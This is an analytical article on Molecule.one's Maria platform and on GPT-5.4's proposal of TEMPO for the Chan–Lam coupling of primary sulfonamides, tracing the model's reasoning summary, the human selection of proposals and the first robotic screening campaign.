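**Maria Data** is the collection of results, which the company puts at 400,000 reactions and 40 million data points. That is 100 data points per reaction, so the count presumably includes individual instrument readings. Byrski calls it the largest publicly known data set of its kind. Outsiders cannot easily check its size or quality because the company treats the data as its main commercial asset. Byrski also told Buntz (*OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, 2026) that there was no plan to release the raw data from the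 TEMPO screens.

Molecule.one also says on its homepage that the laboratory generated the data "at Maria AI's direction". This may be true of recent experiments, but it is doubtful for the whole collection. The October 2025 post describes at length the robots, chemists and prediction models involved in the first 300,000 reactions, but does not mention an agent called Maria.

### Customers and expansion

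In June 2025 Molecule.one won a $1 million AI challenge run by Standard Industries, the American group that owns the chemical maker W. R. Grace. Molecule.one credits the win to its work on retrosynthesis. One of its 2025 papers, *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis*, addresses the well-known problem that retrosynthesis models may propose steps that would never work. The paper's method filters out implausible reactions and uses retrieved examples to score the rest.

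The prize led to a contract between Grace and Molecule.one, which announced a project in December 2025 to find better ways to make peptide building blocks. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, such as semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic. The project was similar to OpenAI and Molecule.one's work on Chan–Lam coupling a few months later, which also tried to improve a known type of reaction so that manufacturers could use it. Molecule.one has also had customers outside the drug industry, including Osmo, which designs scents.

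Molecule.one's revenue tripled in 2025 to more than 10 million złoty (about €2.3 million), and Byrski says the company made a profit. The funding database Tech.eu lists the Standard Industries prize as a grant of €864,000. If the company counted the prize as revenue, it would make up more than a third of the year's total.

Since the TEMPO announcement in June 2026, the company has tried to use the publicity to grow. Byrski moved to the United States in 2026 and told XYZ that he was preparing an American funding round and a second laboratory there. He also planned to triple revenue again and to add several dozen people to a staff of 30, most of them in Poland. Tech.eu listed no new investment as of September 21, 2026, but this is weak evidence because it also omits the company's earlier rounds. The company now licenses Maria to drug companies, contract manufacturers and AI developers, and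 says it will soon add tests of how the body handles a compound and whether the compound is toxic.

The largest new partnership is with Google DeepMind. In a project that began on October 2, 2026, the two companies connected Gemini 4 Argon to Maria and asked the model for a new reaction of scientific or commercial value. It proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the pieces on either side would join through a carbon–carbon bond. Almost all of the first 384 experiments failed because two ingredients were incompatible, a problem that both the chemists and the AI had missed. Chemists found the fault, and by November 1 the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials, Syzov reports. The trade site chemeurope.com covered the result in *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI in 31 days*. The platform doesn't depend on GPT-5.4, since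 Maria was working with a competitor's model within months of the OpenAI project.

### How the OpenAI partnership arose

The partnership began with a personal connection between Byrski and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who is Polish and studied at the University of Warsaw. Byrski told Buntz that they knew each other before the project, and that they had studied together and met through friends from competitive mathematics and programming. In his interview with XYZ, he said that mutual friends from the university had enabled his team to meet Pachocki, and that "our Polish roots helped us". The second account makes the acquaintance sound more recent, but both can be true if Byrski already knew Pachocki slightly and friends later brought the companies together. In both accounts, he says the two sides soon found they had the same ideas about what AI could do for science.

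The companies also had practical reasons to work together. GPT-5.4 could propose experiments but could not run them, and Molecule.one had a laboratory that could test thousands of reactions within weeks. Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, argues in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026) that a round of 5,000 reactions leaves room for unlikely ideas, which chemists have to pass over when they can run only a few experiments. He thinks TEMPO would probably have been dropped from a smaller program.

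Molecule.one's product roadmap of June 2024, written before GPT-5.4 existed, assumed that the company's AI would make its first scientific discovery in the first quarter of 2026. Byrski says the company missed that date by a month.

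## March 2026: the open-ended prompt and the choice of primary sulfonamides

GPT-5.4 received its first prompt on March 4, 2026, and the team shared the results with outside chemists on June 4. Byrski told XYZ that the breakthrough came about two and a half months after the first prompt, or around the middle of May.

OpenAI describes the goal of the first prompts as improving "one of several important reaction classes". A reaction class is a family of reactions that form a bond in the same way, such as Chan–Lam coupling. OpenAI does not name the other classes. The first prompts did not mention TEMPO or, as far as the published evidence shows, sulfonamides.

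### Generating and ranking proposals

Molecule.one's chemists used a template for their prompts, asking GPT-5.4 to consider whether some general strategy, X, "can be usefully applied to improve reaction class Y". One example is increasing the substrate scope of Chan–Lam coupling, the range of starting materials it works on. The template doesn't restrict GPT-5.4 to a list of additives or catalysts, and Jastrzębski stresses that the model had no "fixed menu".

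The two blanks still narrow the task considerably, because Y determines the reaction and X can determine what counts as an improvement. A prompt about substrate scope would lead the model to look for molecules that couple badly, and primary sulfonamides are an obvious candidate. OpenAI does not say which strategy the prompt behind the TEMPO proposal contained.

GPT-5.4 ran inside a harness, software that feeds it prompts and collects the answers, and produced thousands of research proposals. It also ranked them, using grading prompts that people had written. The criteria included novelty and tractability, roughly how feasible a project is. A model that grades its own work can repeat its oversights. For example, if it misses an earlier paper while writing a proposal, it may well miss the same paper when it scores the proposal for novelty.

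The work had three phases. At the end of each, chemists read a short list of the highest-ranked proposals and passed a few on with suggestions for refining them. They finally chose four proposals for the laboratory, including OAI-M1-03, which led to TEMPO. Byrski says the four addressed different scientific problems.

Because GPT-5.4 ranked the proposals, no chemist had to read thousands of them, but chemists were unlikely to see any it ranked low. The number of proposals also affects how much credit the model deserves for any single idea, since a few good ones are to be expected among thousands, and finding them depends on the ranking and the chemists' judgment. It would help to know how many of the other proposals also focused on sulfonamides, but OpenAI gives no figure.

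### Green solvents and boric acid

The main source for how the model arrived at sulfonamides is OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, a summary of the reasoning behind that proposal. GPT-5.4 began by looking for a carbon–nitrogen coupling suited to manufacturing. The reaction would use less copper, air as the oxidant, no added ligand (a molecule that binds to copper and changes how it reacts), and a solvent that was water-based or at least slow to evaporate. The model passed over electrochemical, light-driven and nickel-based versions because they moved too far from simple copper chemistry in air.

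It began with deep eutectic solvents, mixtures, often of a salt and a compound such as urea, that melt at a much lower temperature than their ingredients. In 2023 Cicco and co-workers had coupled primary amines at room temperature in a mixture of choline acetate and urea, and shown that the system could be recycled. But their method needed 20 mol% copper, a strong base and careful drying, and electron-poor anilines gave lower yields. GPT-5.4 rejected a "green" solvent as too general a goal and aimed instead for a coupling that needed little copper and no base.

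A computational study by Pooventhiran then suggested boric acid, a by-product of every Chan–Lam coupling, as an additive. According to the calculations, it could stabilize the copper intermediates and help the ring transfer without a base. The calculated energy barriers were 26.4 kilocalories per mole for the ring transfer and 25.4 for the later steps that form the new bond. Such calculations are often off by more than this one-kilocalorie difference, so they could not show which stage was slower. GPT-5.4 also considered that boric acid might do harm, for instance by making the amine less reactive or changing how well the copper dissolved.

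The model's first complete plan was to test boric acid on ordinary amines. It combined 50 boronic acids with 10 nitrogen partners, including anilines, aminopyridines and cyclic secondary amines. Some difficult pairs were included to show whether boric acid could improve a poor coupling or only worked well where the reaction was already easy. A second round would lower the copper from about 5 mol% to 0.25 mol%. GPT-5.4's target was broad activity with no more than 1 to 2 mol% copper, at most a tenth of the amount in the eventual TEMPO recipe.

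By then the model had considered sulfonamides and set them aside because, according to OpenAI's summary, they "seem likely to complicate product assignment", the task of matching each signal from the instrument to a particular compound. It also dropped a plan to add cheap amino acids as ligands, after literature searches found too little support.

### The turn to sulfonamides

GPT-5.4 dropped ordinary amines because other chemists had already published Chan–Lam couplings that needed no added base, so even a good result would have been only modestly new. It called primary sulfonamides a "sharper target" and based most of its case for them on the study by Gandhi and colleagues in Abigail Doyle's group.

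The study had shown that few chemists had tried the reaction and that it worked unevenly. GPT-5.4 listed the weak nitrogen and the risk of a second ring attaching as the main difficulties. It also identified room for improvement for manufacturing, since the best recipes still needed a chlorinated solvent or a strong base.

Identifying the products had earlier been a worry, but it now became a reason to choose primary sulfonamides. A sulfonamide that has gained two rings is heavier than one that has gained one, so a mass spectrometer can distinguish them. Double arylation was therefore "a measurable selectivity problem rather than an ambiguous side reaction".

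This is correct, but it doesn't explain the switch to sulfonamides very well. The difference in mass was the same when the model rejected sulfonamides. It also applies to the anilines and primary alkyl amines in the previous plan, which also have two hydrogens on the nitrogen and can pick up a second ring. The Gandhi–Doyle study is the more likely cause, because it documented a recent, specific gap in the literature, which is useful for a proposal that will be graded on novelty.

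The new substrates also needed a base, and boric acid is not one, so GPT-5.4 added fluoride to the plan. Cesium fluoride had been one of the better bases in the Gandhi–Doyle screen, and fluoride might also bind to the boron and make the carbon–boron bond easier to break. GPT-5.4 based this second idea mainly on a 2015 study in which copper fluoride had improved carbon–oxygen couplings, but treated that evidence as only suggestive. It also noted that cesium fluoride had changed the boronic acid less completely than potassium tert-butoxide in ethanol, as measured by nuclear magnetic resonance.

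The case for boric acid mistakenly described it as having "only computational support for amine coupling", in the words of OpenAI's summary. There was experimental support too. Vantourout and colleagues had shown in 2017 that boric acid can improve amine couplings of boronic esters, as Rzymkowski and colleagues explain in their introduction. In these esters, an alcohol such as pinacol has replaced the boron's two OH groups. Boric acid captures the pinacol they release, which would otherwise bind the copper, and it speeds up the oxidation of copper(I). The first benefit would not apply to boronic acids, which release no pinacol, but the second might. The 2017 paper appears later in the summary, in phase 2, so GPT-5.4 had probably not yet found it. Someone could also have introduced the error when condensing the reasoning.

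### The plan at the end of phase 1

Phase 1 ended with a plan to test whether fluoride and boric acid work better together than separately. The plan kept the 50 boronic acids and replaced the 10 amines with 10 primary sulfonamides, making 500 substrate pairs. Each pair would be tested with ten recipes, for 5,000 reactions in all. The table groups the recipes by copper loading and solvent.

| Copper acetate (mol%) | Base or additive | Solvent, mixed with water | Recipes |
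|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,6-lutidine, potassium carbonate or cesium fluoride | Dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) | 3 |
| 1 | Cesium fluoride, potassium fluoride or boric acid, each alone | DMSO | 3 |
| 1 | Boric acid with either fluoride | DMSO | 2 |
| 1 | Boric acid with either fluoride | Propylene carbonate | 2 |

The three recipes with 20 mol% copper served as a benchmark. Ideally, one of the other recipes would perform almost as well with a twentieth of the copper. GPT-5.4 predicted that the recipe with boric acid alone might fail, but included it to distinguish cooperation between the two additives from the effect of one. It included potassium fluoride because it is cheaper than the cesium salt. Propylene carbonate evaporates slowly, which suited the original aim, but the model had found no direct precedent for using it in Chan–Lam coupling.

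A second round would test the 300 most informative pairs with 16 recipes each, for a total of 4,800 reactions. The recipes combined four copper levels, boric acid present or absent, and two ratios of the starting materials. GPT-5.4's first design was meant to test an excess of sulfonamide, but it changed only the amount of boronic acid. The corrected design used 20 millimoles per liter of sulfonamide with 30 of boronic acid, then swapped the two concentrations. The total stayed at 50, so a higher total concentration could not explain a difference in results. With more sulfonamide than boronic acid, fewer molecules should gain a second ring.

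No recipe contained TEMPO or any other added oxidant, and all the reactions would run under air, as the original aim required. GPT-5.4 had considered that boric acid might help copper(I) return to copper(II), but it had not yet planned to test the oxidant itself. It planned those tests in phase 2, after chemists asked it to keep the same range of substrates and explore different conditions.

Little of this plan reached the laboratory apart from the choice of primary sulfonamides and the approximate number of reactions. The model had set out to design a coupling that used little copper and only air as the oxidant, but the best TEMPO recipe used 20 mol% copper and an added oxidant. Molecule.one's two campaigns each had about as many reactions as the plan, with fewer substrate pairs and many more recipes. Totals of 5,000 and 4,800 recur in the later plans, so the prompts or the harness presumably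 specified the laboratory's capacity.

### How far to trust the reasoning summary

OpenAI published a "rewritten summary" of GPT-5.4's chain of thought, the text the model wrote while working toward an answer. Jastrzębski calls it "abridged". The summary is 9,574 words long and covers all three phases, but OpenAI does not say how long the original was, or who or what rewrote it. It is also unclear whether the summary of each phase follows a single run of the model or combines several.

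The summary is most useful as a record of the plans. It gives concentrations, volumes and numbers of reactions in enough detail for a chemist to check the arithmetic. It also names the study behind many of its claims about earlier work, including the count of earlier sulfonamide couplings, so a reader can compare them with the original.

The summary is probably also reliable about the general order of ideas. It came out after OpenAI had announced that TEMPO worked, yet it still includes the green solvents, the initial rejection of sulfonamides and the faulty test of ratios, which an editor who wanted to make the model look good could have cut. Jastrzębski, who had every reason to present the document favorably, also describes some of the chemical reasoning as unclear or simplistic.

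The reasons behind each decision are less certain. If the summary gives two reasons for choosing sulfonamides, the original may have contained ten, and the person or program that shortened it may have kept the two that made the clearest story. GPT-5.4 could also have mentioned TEMPO in passing in text that the summary leaves out, although the final plan of phase 1 certainly did not include it.

Publishing the full text would settle only some of these questions, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its answer. The summary also covers only a proposal that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often the same kind of reasoning failed.

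### Who chose the problem

People chose the reaction and the purpose. According to Jastrzębski, who gives the most specific account, Molecule.one set a deliberately broad goal, "to improve Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing". In its announcement, OpenAI refers in one place to several reaction classes and in another to Chan–Lam coupling for process chemistry, which adapts reactions to industrial production. These descriptions can both be right if different prompts named different reactions, as the template suggests. The reasoning that led to TEMPO was about Chan–Lam coupling from its first sentence.

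OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that GPT-5.4 "independently identified primary sulfonamides" as a difficult and valuable class of substrate. Phase 1 provides good evidence for this. The model started with ordinary amines and dismissed sulfonamides as awkward to analyze, which it is unlikely to have done if the prompt had asked for sulfonamides.

There is less evidence that GPT-5.4 chose primary sulfonamides for their medical value. In the summary of phase 1, its reasons are the gap in the literature and the measurable side reaction, with no mention of medicines. In the preprint, Rzymkowski and colleagues justify the choice by how common sulfonamides are in medicinal chemistry, without mentioning the model. GPT-5.4 may have made the same argument in a passage that the summary omits.

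Byrski has given the model more credit. He told Buntz that GPT-5.4 "proposed the research topic: primary sulfonamide Chan-Lam coupling", though the coupling was already in the assignment. He told XYZ that the collaboration had worked "without a critical role for humans", which is hard to reconcile with the chemists' part in setting the goal and selecting proposals. OpenAI, by contrast, says that human judgment "remained essential". Molecule.one's homepage has a headline about "Autonomous Discovery" above a sentence about "near-autonomous research".

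Even the model's own choice of problem owed much to human chemists. Doyle's group had described the problem in print 14 months before the first prompt, and GPT-5.4 selected it as a better fit for the assignment than its earlier candidates. Researchers often find topics this way. Doing so takes judgment, but it is a smaller achievement than identifying a problem that nobody had described.

Chemists also had to approve the choice. GPT-5.4 had moved from solvents to boric acid and from amines to sulfonamides within a single phase, and it could have changed its proposal again. It stayed with sulfonamides because the chemists advanced this proposal to the next phase and told the model to keep the same substrates.

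## How TEMPO entered the plan

Phase 2 began when Molecule.one's chemists asked GPT-5.4 to keep the same substrates and explore different reaction conditions. The one-sentence description of this prompt in OpenAI's summary does not mention oxidants. GPT-5.4 could no longer change the 50 boronic acids and 10 primary sulfonamides, so any new idea had to involve the other ingredients.

The model first ruled out other boron compounds, because they would change one of the coupling partners, and light-driven and electrochemical versions, because they are a different kind of reaction. It also judged that another general search for good reaction conditions would add little, since Gandhi and colleagues had already done one. Instead, it looked for a specific reason the coupling fails when copper is scarce.

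### Five possible bottlenecks

The nine plans in Phase 2 together test five explanations. In each plan, the laboratory would run ten recipes on all 500 substrate pairs, mostly with 1 or 2 mol% copper, and then study a smaller set of pairs in more detail.

Four of the nine plans dealt mainly with ligands. A sulfonamide might trap a copper atom by binding it through both its nitrogen and one of its oxygens, and a ligand that occupied those positions on the copper could prevent this. The idea came from work by Han and co-workers on sulfenamides, which are related to sulfonamides but have no oxygen on the sulfur. Their ligand, PyBox, binds copper at three points and stops a sulfenamide from binding it through both sulfur and nitrogen. GPT-5.4 planned to compare ligands that bind copper at two points with ligands that bind it at three. If the three-point ligands gave no advantage, or slowed the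 reaction, the explanation would fail.

The model's main source contained closer evidence. Gandhi and colleagues had calculated that some of their sulfonamides can bind copper at two points, including two of the four whose yields their neural network predicted least accurately. OpenAI's summary omits this but includes a finding that fits the idea less well, that sulfonamides with nitrogen-containing rings, which give copper extra places to bind, did better than average.

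Another plan was to vary the copper salt. An older study had proposed that acetate forms a bridge between copper and boron just before the ring transfer. If so, copper salts without acetate should work poorly unless potassium acetate is added. GPT-5.4 chose copper triflate, tetrafluoroborate and chloride for the test, each with and without added acetate. If the acetate made no difference, the simple bridge model would be wrong. Allan Watson's recipe already gave some reason to doubt the model, because it produces good yields without acetate.

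Diols, such as pinacol and ethylene glycol, have two OH groups and bind reversibly to boron. A diol might therefore release the boronic acid slowly, leaving less of it available to add a second ring to the product. If this worked, double arylation would decrease with no loss of the desired product. If the reaction became faster instead, the slow-release idea would be wrong, because the boronic acid would be transferring its ring more easily with the diol attached. A slower reaction could mean that the diol was tying up copper, as Vantourout and colleagues had already seen with pinacol.

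The plan for the base drew on a suggestion by Gandhi and colleagues that the ions accompanying copper affect how easily it gives up electrons. GPT-5.4 proposed a grid of potassium and cesium carbonates and fluorides, each with and without 18-crown-6, a ring-shaped molecule that wraps around potassium ions. If the potassium salts matched the cesium salts only with the crown ether, the difference without it would probably be due to how well the salts dissolved or how freely their negative ions could react. If the salts showed no consistent difference, a general counterion effect would be unlikely.

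The remaining explanation was that air restores copper(II) too slowly. Each molecule of product turns two copper(II) atoms into copper(I), so a 30% yield requires each copper atom to go through copper(I) about three times with 20 mol% copper and about 60 times with 1 mol%. Slow reoxidation should therefore reduce the yield much more when there is less copper. GPT-5.4 predicted that a mild oxidant would improve the yield for some of the substrate pairs without producing much phenol or biaryl, the product of homocoupling. If no oxidant helped, something else was probably limiting the reaction. More product accompanied by more phenol would not count as a success, because the oxidant would also be destroying boronic acid.

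### TEMPO's path through the plans

TEMPO first appears in the opening plan of phase 2, where one of the ten recipes combines it with the ligand phenanthroline. The summary calls it "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". The probe was uncertain because TEMPO might help copper(I) return to copper(II), trap radicals or bind to the copper.

The second and third plans leave TEMPO out. While working on the third, GPT-5.4 considered combining copper with nitroxyls such as TEMPO. It judged the precedent for TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling to be weak and used a peroxide to test the effect of oxidation.

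The fourth plan was the first devoted to oxidants, and TEMPO was one of the seven it included. No other plan in phase 2 would have tested TEMPO without a ligand in the first round. But the second round would compare only the best peroxide, the best inorganic oxidant and benzoquinone, so TEMPO would have been dropped even if it had outperformed every other oxidant in the first.

TEMPO returned in the eighth plan, this time with four different ligands. By then GPT-5.4 had found "an older direct Cu(OAc)2/TEMPO Chan–Lam precedent", almost certainly the 2001 paper from Lam's group. Jastrzębski suggests that the model connected TEMPO's use in related oxidations with its role as a test for radicals. That may be how the idea began, but the model had also found, before it wrote the final plan, that chemists had used TEMPO in the Chan–Lam coupling.

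The eighth plan was clever, but its first round was poorly matched to the question. If only the ligand helped, that would suggest the sulfonamide had been binding the copper. If both TEMPO and benzoquinone helped, the likely problem was slow reoxidation. If benzoquinone helped but TEMPO did harm, TEMPO was probably trapping radicals that the reaction needed. The first round included no benzoquinone and never used TEMPO without a ligand, so the laboratory could not have told these cases apart until the second round.

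The ninth plan, which closed phase 2, was entirely about oxidants but did not include TEMPO. The candidates were N-methylmorpholine N-oxide (NMO), benzoquinone, Selectfluor, hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and ammonium persulfate. The summary gives no explicit reason for the omission, but it does say that a broad study of ligands or "radical-mediator" additives would overlap with an earlier plan. GPT-5.4 had just proposed TEMPO in such a study, so it may have left it out here to keep the two proposals distinct.

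After phase 2, the chemists again read the top proposals and suggested keeping the plan's structure and asking the model to "polish small design choices". The first revision in phase 3 kept the same six oxidants. In the second, GPT-5.4 treated hydrogen peroxide, Oxone and persulfate as largely redundant, since all three served as harsh oxidants to compare with the mild ones. It replaced hydrogen peroxide, which can release gas and oxidize the solvent DMSO, and Oxone, which adds a lot of salt, with TEMPO and the peroxide TBHP.

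GPT-5.4 still did not predict that TEMPO would work. A higher yield would suggest that TEMPO was carrying electrons from copper to oxygen, while a lower yield with fewer side products would suggest that it was trapping radicals or disabling the catalyst. The planned dose was only 20 mol%, which makes sense for a carrier that air can regenerate. Each TEMPO molecule takes up one electron and forming each product molecule releases two, so without regeneration this dose could account for a yield of at most 10%. The best recipe eventually used ten times as much TEMPO.

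The discovery probably depended on the late substitution. When the laboratory tested the two mildest oxidants from the ninth plan, NMO had little effect on the mean yield and benzoquinone lowered it, according to Rzymkowski and colleagues. Those results alone would have given GPT-5.4 little reason to pursue oxidants further. Even this program left TEMPO out of several plans, which supports Jastrzębski's argument that a smaller one would probably have skipped it.

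### The final written plan

The proposal from phase 3 kept the 50 boronic acids, 10 sulfonamides and 10 recipes of the earlier plans, for a total of 5,000 reactions. All the recipes used copper acetate in a mixture of DMSO and water, under air, at 55 °C for 18 hours.

| Copper (mol%) | Base | Added oxidant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,6-lutidine | None | Conventional benchmark |
| 20 | Cesium fluoride | None | Benchmark with the main base |
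| 1 | Cesium fluoride | None | Baseline for the oxidants |
| 2 | Cesium fluoride | None | Effect of doubling the copper |
| 1 | Cesium fluoride | NMO | Cleaner reoxidation of copper |
| 1 | Cesium fluoride | Benzoquinone | Cleaner reoxidation of copper |
| 1 | Cesium fluoride | Selectfluor | Cleaner reoxidation of copper |
| 1 | Cesium fluoride | TBHP | Harsh oxidant for comparison |
| 1 | Cesium fluoride | Ammonium persulfate | Harsh oxidant for comparison |
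| 1 | Cesium fluoride | TEMPO | Electron carrier or radical trap |

A single well holds 50 µL with 20 millimoles of sulfonamide per liter, which is 1 µmol. The boronic acid, at 30 millimoles per liter, comes to 1.5 µmol, or 1.5 equivalents. A robot adds 2.5 µL of a solution containing 4 millimoles of copper per liter, which supplies 0.01 µmol, or 1 mol%. To reach 2 mol%, the laboratory would use the same volume of a solution twice as strong.

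The reagents come dissolved in either DMSO or water, so adding an oxidant also changes the solvent mixture, and a chemist could mistake the effect of extra water for the effect of the oxidant. GPT-5.4 avoided this by keeping the volumes of DMSO and water constant. It paired 4 µL of each oxidant solution with 4 µL of the other solvent. An earlier draft gives the resulting mixture as about 62% DMSO and 38% water, which matches the volumes in that draft if the copper and cesium fluoride are in water and the rest of the well is filled with the 7:3 mixture from phase 2.

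At the end of each reaction, the laboratory would add EDTA to bind the copper, and sulfite or thiosulfate to destroy leftover oxidant, which could otherwise keep changing the mixture before the measurement. It would then test the mixture for the desired product, the doubly arylated product, phenol, biaryl, and the boronic acid's ring with a hydrogen in place of the boron.

A second round would apply 16 recipes to 300 of the pairs. Nine combined each of three copper levels, from 0.25 to 1 mol%, with air alone, the best mild oxidant or the best harsh one. Four more tested propylene carbonate as a solvent. Another halved the dose of the mild oxidant to test whether air could replace part of it. The last two added either more cesium fluoride or the solvent diglyme. If only these two improved the yield, the ring transfer from boron to copper would be the more likely bottleneck. Diglyme, a minor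 part of this plan, became the main solvent in the best TEMPO recipe.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the reasoning

GPT-5.4 was at its best when designing controls. For example, it included a recipe with 2 mol% copper and no oxidant. If doubling the copper raised the yield as much as adding an oxidant, the reaction might simply have had too little catalyst. Its second round at first included a test that replaced cesium fluoride with potassium tert-butoxide and also changed the solvent. GPT-5.4 removed this test because a better yield could have come from either change. It planned to compare each oxidant with the baseline for the same substrate pair and gave these comparisons more weight than the uncertain absolute yields.

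The model also read its main source carefully for the most part. Its summary correctly reports the number of earlier examples, the 16 sulfonamides that did best under other conditions, and the incomplete effect of cesium fluoride on the boronic acid. From the effect of pure oxygen on Watson's reaction, the model inferred that faster reoxidation could increase double arylation, a sensible warning for a plan built around oxidants. But the summary goes too far in claiming that the sulfonamide data show that nitrogen binds to copper throughout the cycle. Gandhi and colleagues wrote that amines may do so, and based the statement on earlier studies of the mechanism.

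The practical judgments were less consistent. GPT-5.4 dropped hydrogen peroxide partly because it can oxidize DMSO, but kept DMSO as the solvent for persulfate, TBHP and Selectfluor. Molecule.one's chemists saw that the problem extended beyond hydrogen peroxide and removed DMSO, which OpenAI calls the largest human correction to the plan. In phase 2, the model had rejected Selectfluor from one oxidant screen because it might add fluorine to the molecules, but the final plan groups it with the "cleaner" oxidants. The model also treated potassium tert-butoxide with caution because the evidence for it came from a different solvent, but so did the evidence for cesium fluoride, which had worked well in dichloroethane.

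The chemical mechanisms are the weakest part. Jastrzębski concedes that the reasoning about them is "sometimes unclear or simplistic", and the treatment of oxidants is an example. The summary sorts oxidants into mild and harsh without giving any redox potentials, the standard measure of how strongly a substance takes up electrons. A chemist would want those figures to judge which oxidants could restore copper(II). The original reasoning may have included them, but they had no visible influence on the plan.

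GPT-5.4 also missed the possibility that TEMPO might protect the boronic acid. It linked fewer side products to a lower yield, which it treated as a sign that TEMPO was blocking the reaction. In the laboratory, TEMPO both raised the yield and reduced oxidative deboronation. The model could have predicted this, because it had read the 2017 study in which Vantourout and colleagues attributed much of the loss of boronic acid to copper(I). Rzymkowski and colleagues have not established that TEMPO helps by shortening the life of copper(I), but that would have been a reasonable prediction. The plan called for measuring phenol in every well, so the experiment would at least have detected the effect.

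GPT-5.4's central hypothesis was that reoxidation limits some pairs at 1 mol% copper or less. No one has tested it in that form. The lowest copper level the laboratory used was 2.5 mol%, according to the supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues. The strongest result came at 20 mol%, where, by the model's argument, an oxidant should be less necessary.

GPT-5.4 proposed that mild oxidants, especially NMO and benzoquinone, might raise the yield. It also suggested that they might cause fewer side products than harsh oxidants, which is a weaker claim than that they would cause fewer than air. Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, later told Buntz that the model had proposed that "TEMPO-like mild oxidants will help with yield and side products", which makes the hypothesis sound more precise than it was.

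An expert quoted by XYZ compares the choice of TEMPO to Move 37, the unexpected move that helped the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo could play only one move and chose the one it rated highest. GPT-5.4, by contrast, could test ten recipes at once, and it included TEMPO while leaving open whether it would help or harm the reaction.

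## The first campaign: ten oxidants on 96 substrate pairs

Molecule.one kept the main question from GPT-5.4's plan, whether an added oxidant improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides, and the approximate number of reactions. Almost everything else changed before the robot filled the first plate. The campaign tested ten oxidants on 96 substrate pairs with 53 recipes, or 5,088 reactions in total.

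### From the written plan to the plates

| | Written plan | First campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate pairs | 500 (10 sulfonamides, 50 boronic acids) | 96 (12 sulfonamides, 8 boronic acids) |
| Recipes | 10 | 53 |
| Added oxidants | 6 | 10 |
| Copper acetate (mol%) | 1 or 2, with two benchmarks at 20 | 10, 20 or 40 |
| TEMPO (mol%) | 20 | 100 |
| Boronic acid (equivalents) | 1.5 | 1.29 |
| Base | Cesium fluoride, or 2,6-lutidine in one benchmark | Cesium fluoride, potassium carbonate or 2,6-lutidine |
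| Solvent | DMSO and water | Dimethylacetamide (DMA), usually with dioxane or diglyme |
| Temperature | 55 °C | 60 °C, with one recipe at 80 °C |

The plan had a single recipe for each oxidant. The campaign used four to six per oxidant, varying the base, solvent and amount of copper, so a good oxidant was less likely to fail because of an unsuitable base. The tradeoff was a much narrower range of molecules, especially boronic acids.

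The increase in copper prevented the campaign from testing GPT-5.4's hypothesis about scarce copper, since 33 recipes used 10 mol%, six used 20 mol% and 14 used 40 mol%. The planned TEMPO recipe had a tenth as much copper and a fifth as much TEMPO as the campaign's best one. It does not appear in the published tables for either campaign, and it might have shown no benefit.

OpenAI explains only one of the changes, the removal of DMSO, which chemists feared would react with the stronger oxidants. DMSO has a sulfur atom that can take up another oxygen atom, and as a solvent it is present in large excess over everything dissolved in it. An oxidant consumed by DMSO would have looked ineffective, making TEMPO look better by comparison, so removing DMSO made the test fairer.

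It also removed one of GPT-5.4's objections to hydrogen peroxide. The campaign brought back both hydrogen peroxide and Oxone, which the model had dropped. Two other oxidants were new: sodium percarbonate, a solid that releases hydrogen peroxide in water, and Dess–Martin periodinane, a hypervalent iodine compound that chemists normally use to oxidize alcohols. GPT-5.4 had excluded hypervalent iodine compounds from an earlier screen because their effects would be hard to interpret. The laboratory also replaced the planned peroxide, TBHP, with one listed in the tables as tert-butyl peroxide. That name usually means di-tert-butyl peroxide, the most common alternative to air in earlier Chan–Lam work.

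No source says who made these other changes. According to OpenAI, Maria turned the final proposal into experimental grids "with slight corrections by humans", of which the removal of DMSO was the largest. Byrski told Buntz that people made "minor corrections to experimental procedures". But the tenfold increase in copper probably affected the outcome at least as much as the change of solvent. Either Maria made that change, or a person did and OpenAI didn't count it as a correction. The preprint says only that high-performing conditions from the literature, meaning the study by Gandhi and colleagues, inspired the reaction parameters. That would explain the copper, since 20 mol% was standard in that study.

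### One reaction, from the robot to the detector

The best recipe of the campaign combined TEMPO with 10 mol% copper, potassium carbonate and a mixture of DMA and diglyme. The supporting information from Rzymkowski and colleagues is detailed enough to follow a single well through the laboratory.

The laboratory filled the wells in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet containing argon, because the solid bases absorb moisture from the air. An Opentrons robot put 2 µL of sulfonamide solution into the well, followed by 2.58 µL of boronic acid solution. Both solutions contained 200 millimoles per liter, so the volumes set the ratio of 1.29. The robot then added solvent, copper acetate and TEMPO. The well needed only about a tenth of a milligram of potassium carbonate, too little to weigh out as loose powder thousands of times, so the laboratory used beads coated with the base, which a machine can dispense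 more reliably.

The final volume was 28.6 µL, about 30% of it DMA. The chemists were mainly interested in diglyme but could not avoid DMA because the starting materials came dissolved in it. The sulfonamide concentration was 14 millimoles per liter, lower than the 20 in GPT-5.4's plan. According to the preprint, the need to keep everything dissolved limited the concentration.

The staff sealed the plate with aluminum foil in air and left it in a heated shaker at 60 °C for 18 hours. After the plate cooled, they added 190 µL of acetonitrile containing a known amount of caffeine to each well, then an EDTA solution to stop the reaction. They shook the plate for another hour and a half, then centrifuged the liquid through a fine filter.

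The published procedure omits the sulfite or thiosulfate that GPT-5.4 had planned to add at this point. Any strong oxidant left after the 18 hours could therefore have kept reacting with boronic acid while the sample waited for analysis, which would make the strong oxidants look somewhat more destructive than they were during the reaction.

The analysis combined three instruments, abbreviated LC-PDA-MS. Liquid chromatography (LC) pushes half a microliter of the sample through a narrow packed column, and the compounds come out at different times. A photodiode array (PDA) records how much light each compound absorbs at wavelengths from 210 to 500 nanometers. A mass spectrometer (MS) then measures the masses of their ions to identify which signal belongs to the desired product and which to a by-product. Each run took three minutes, so the whole campaign would take more than ten days on a single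 instrument.

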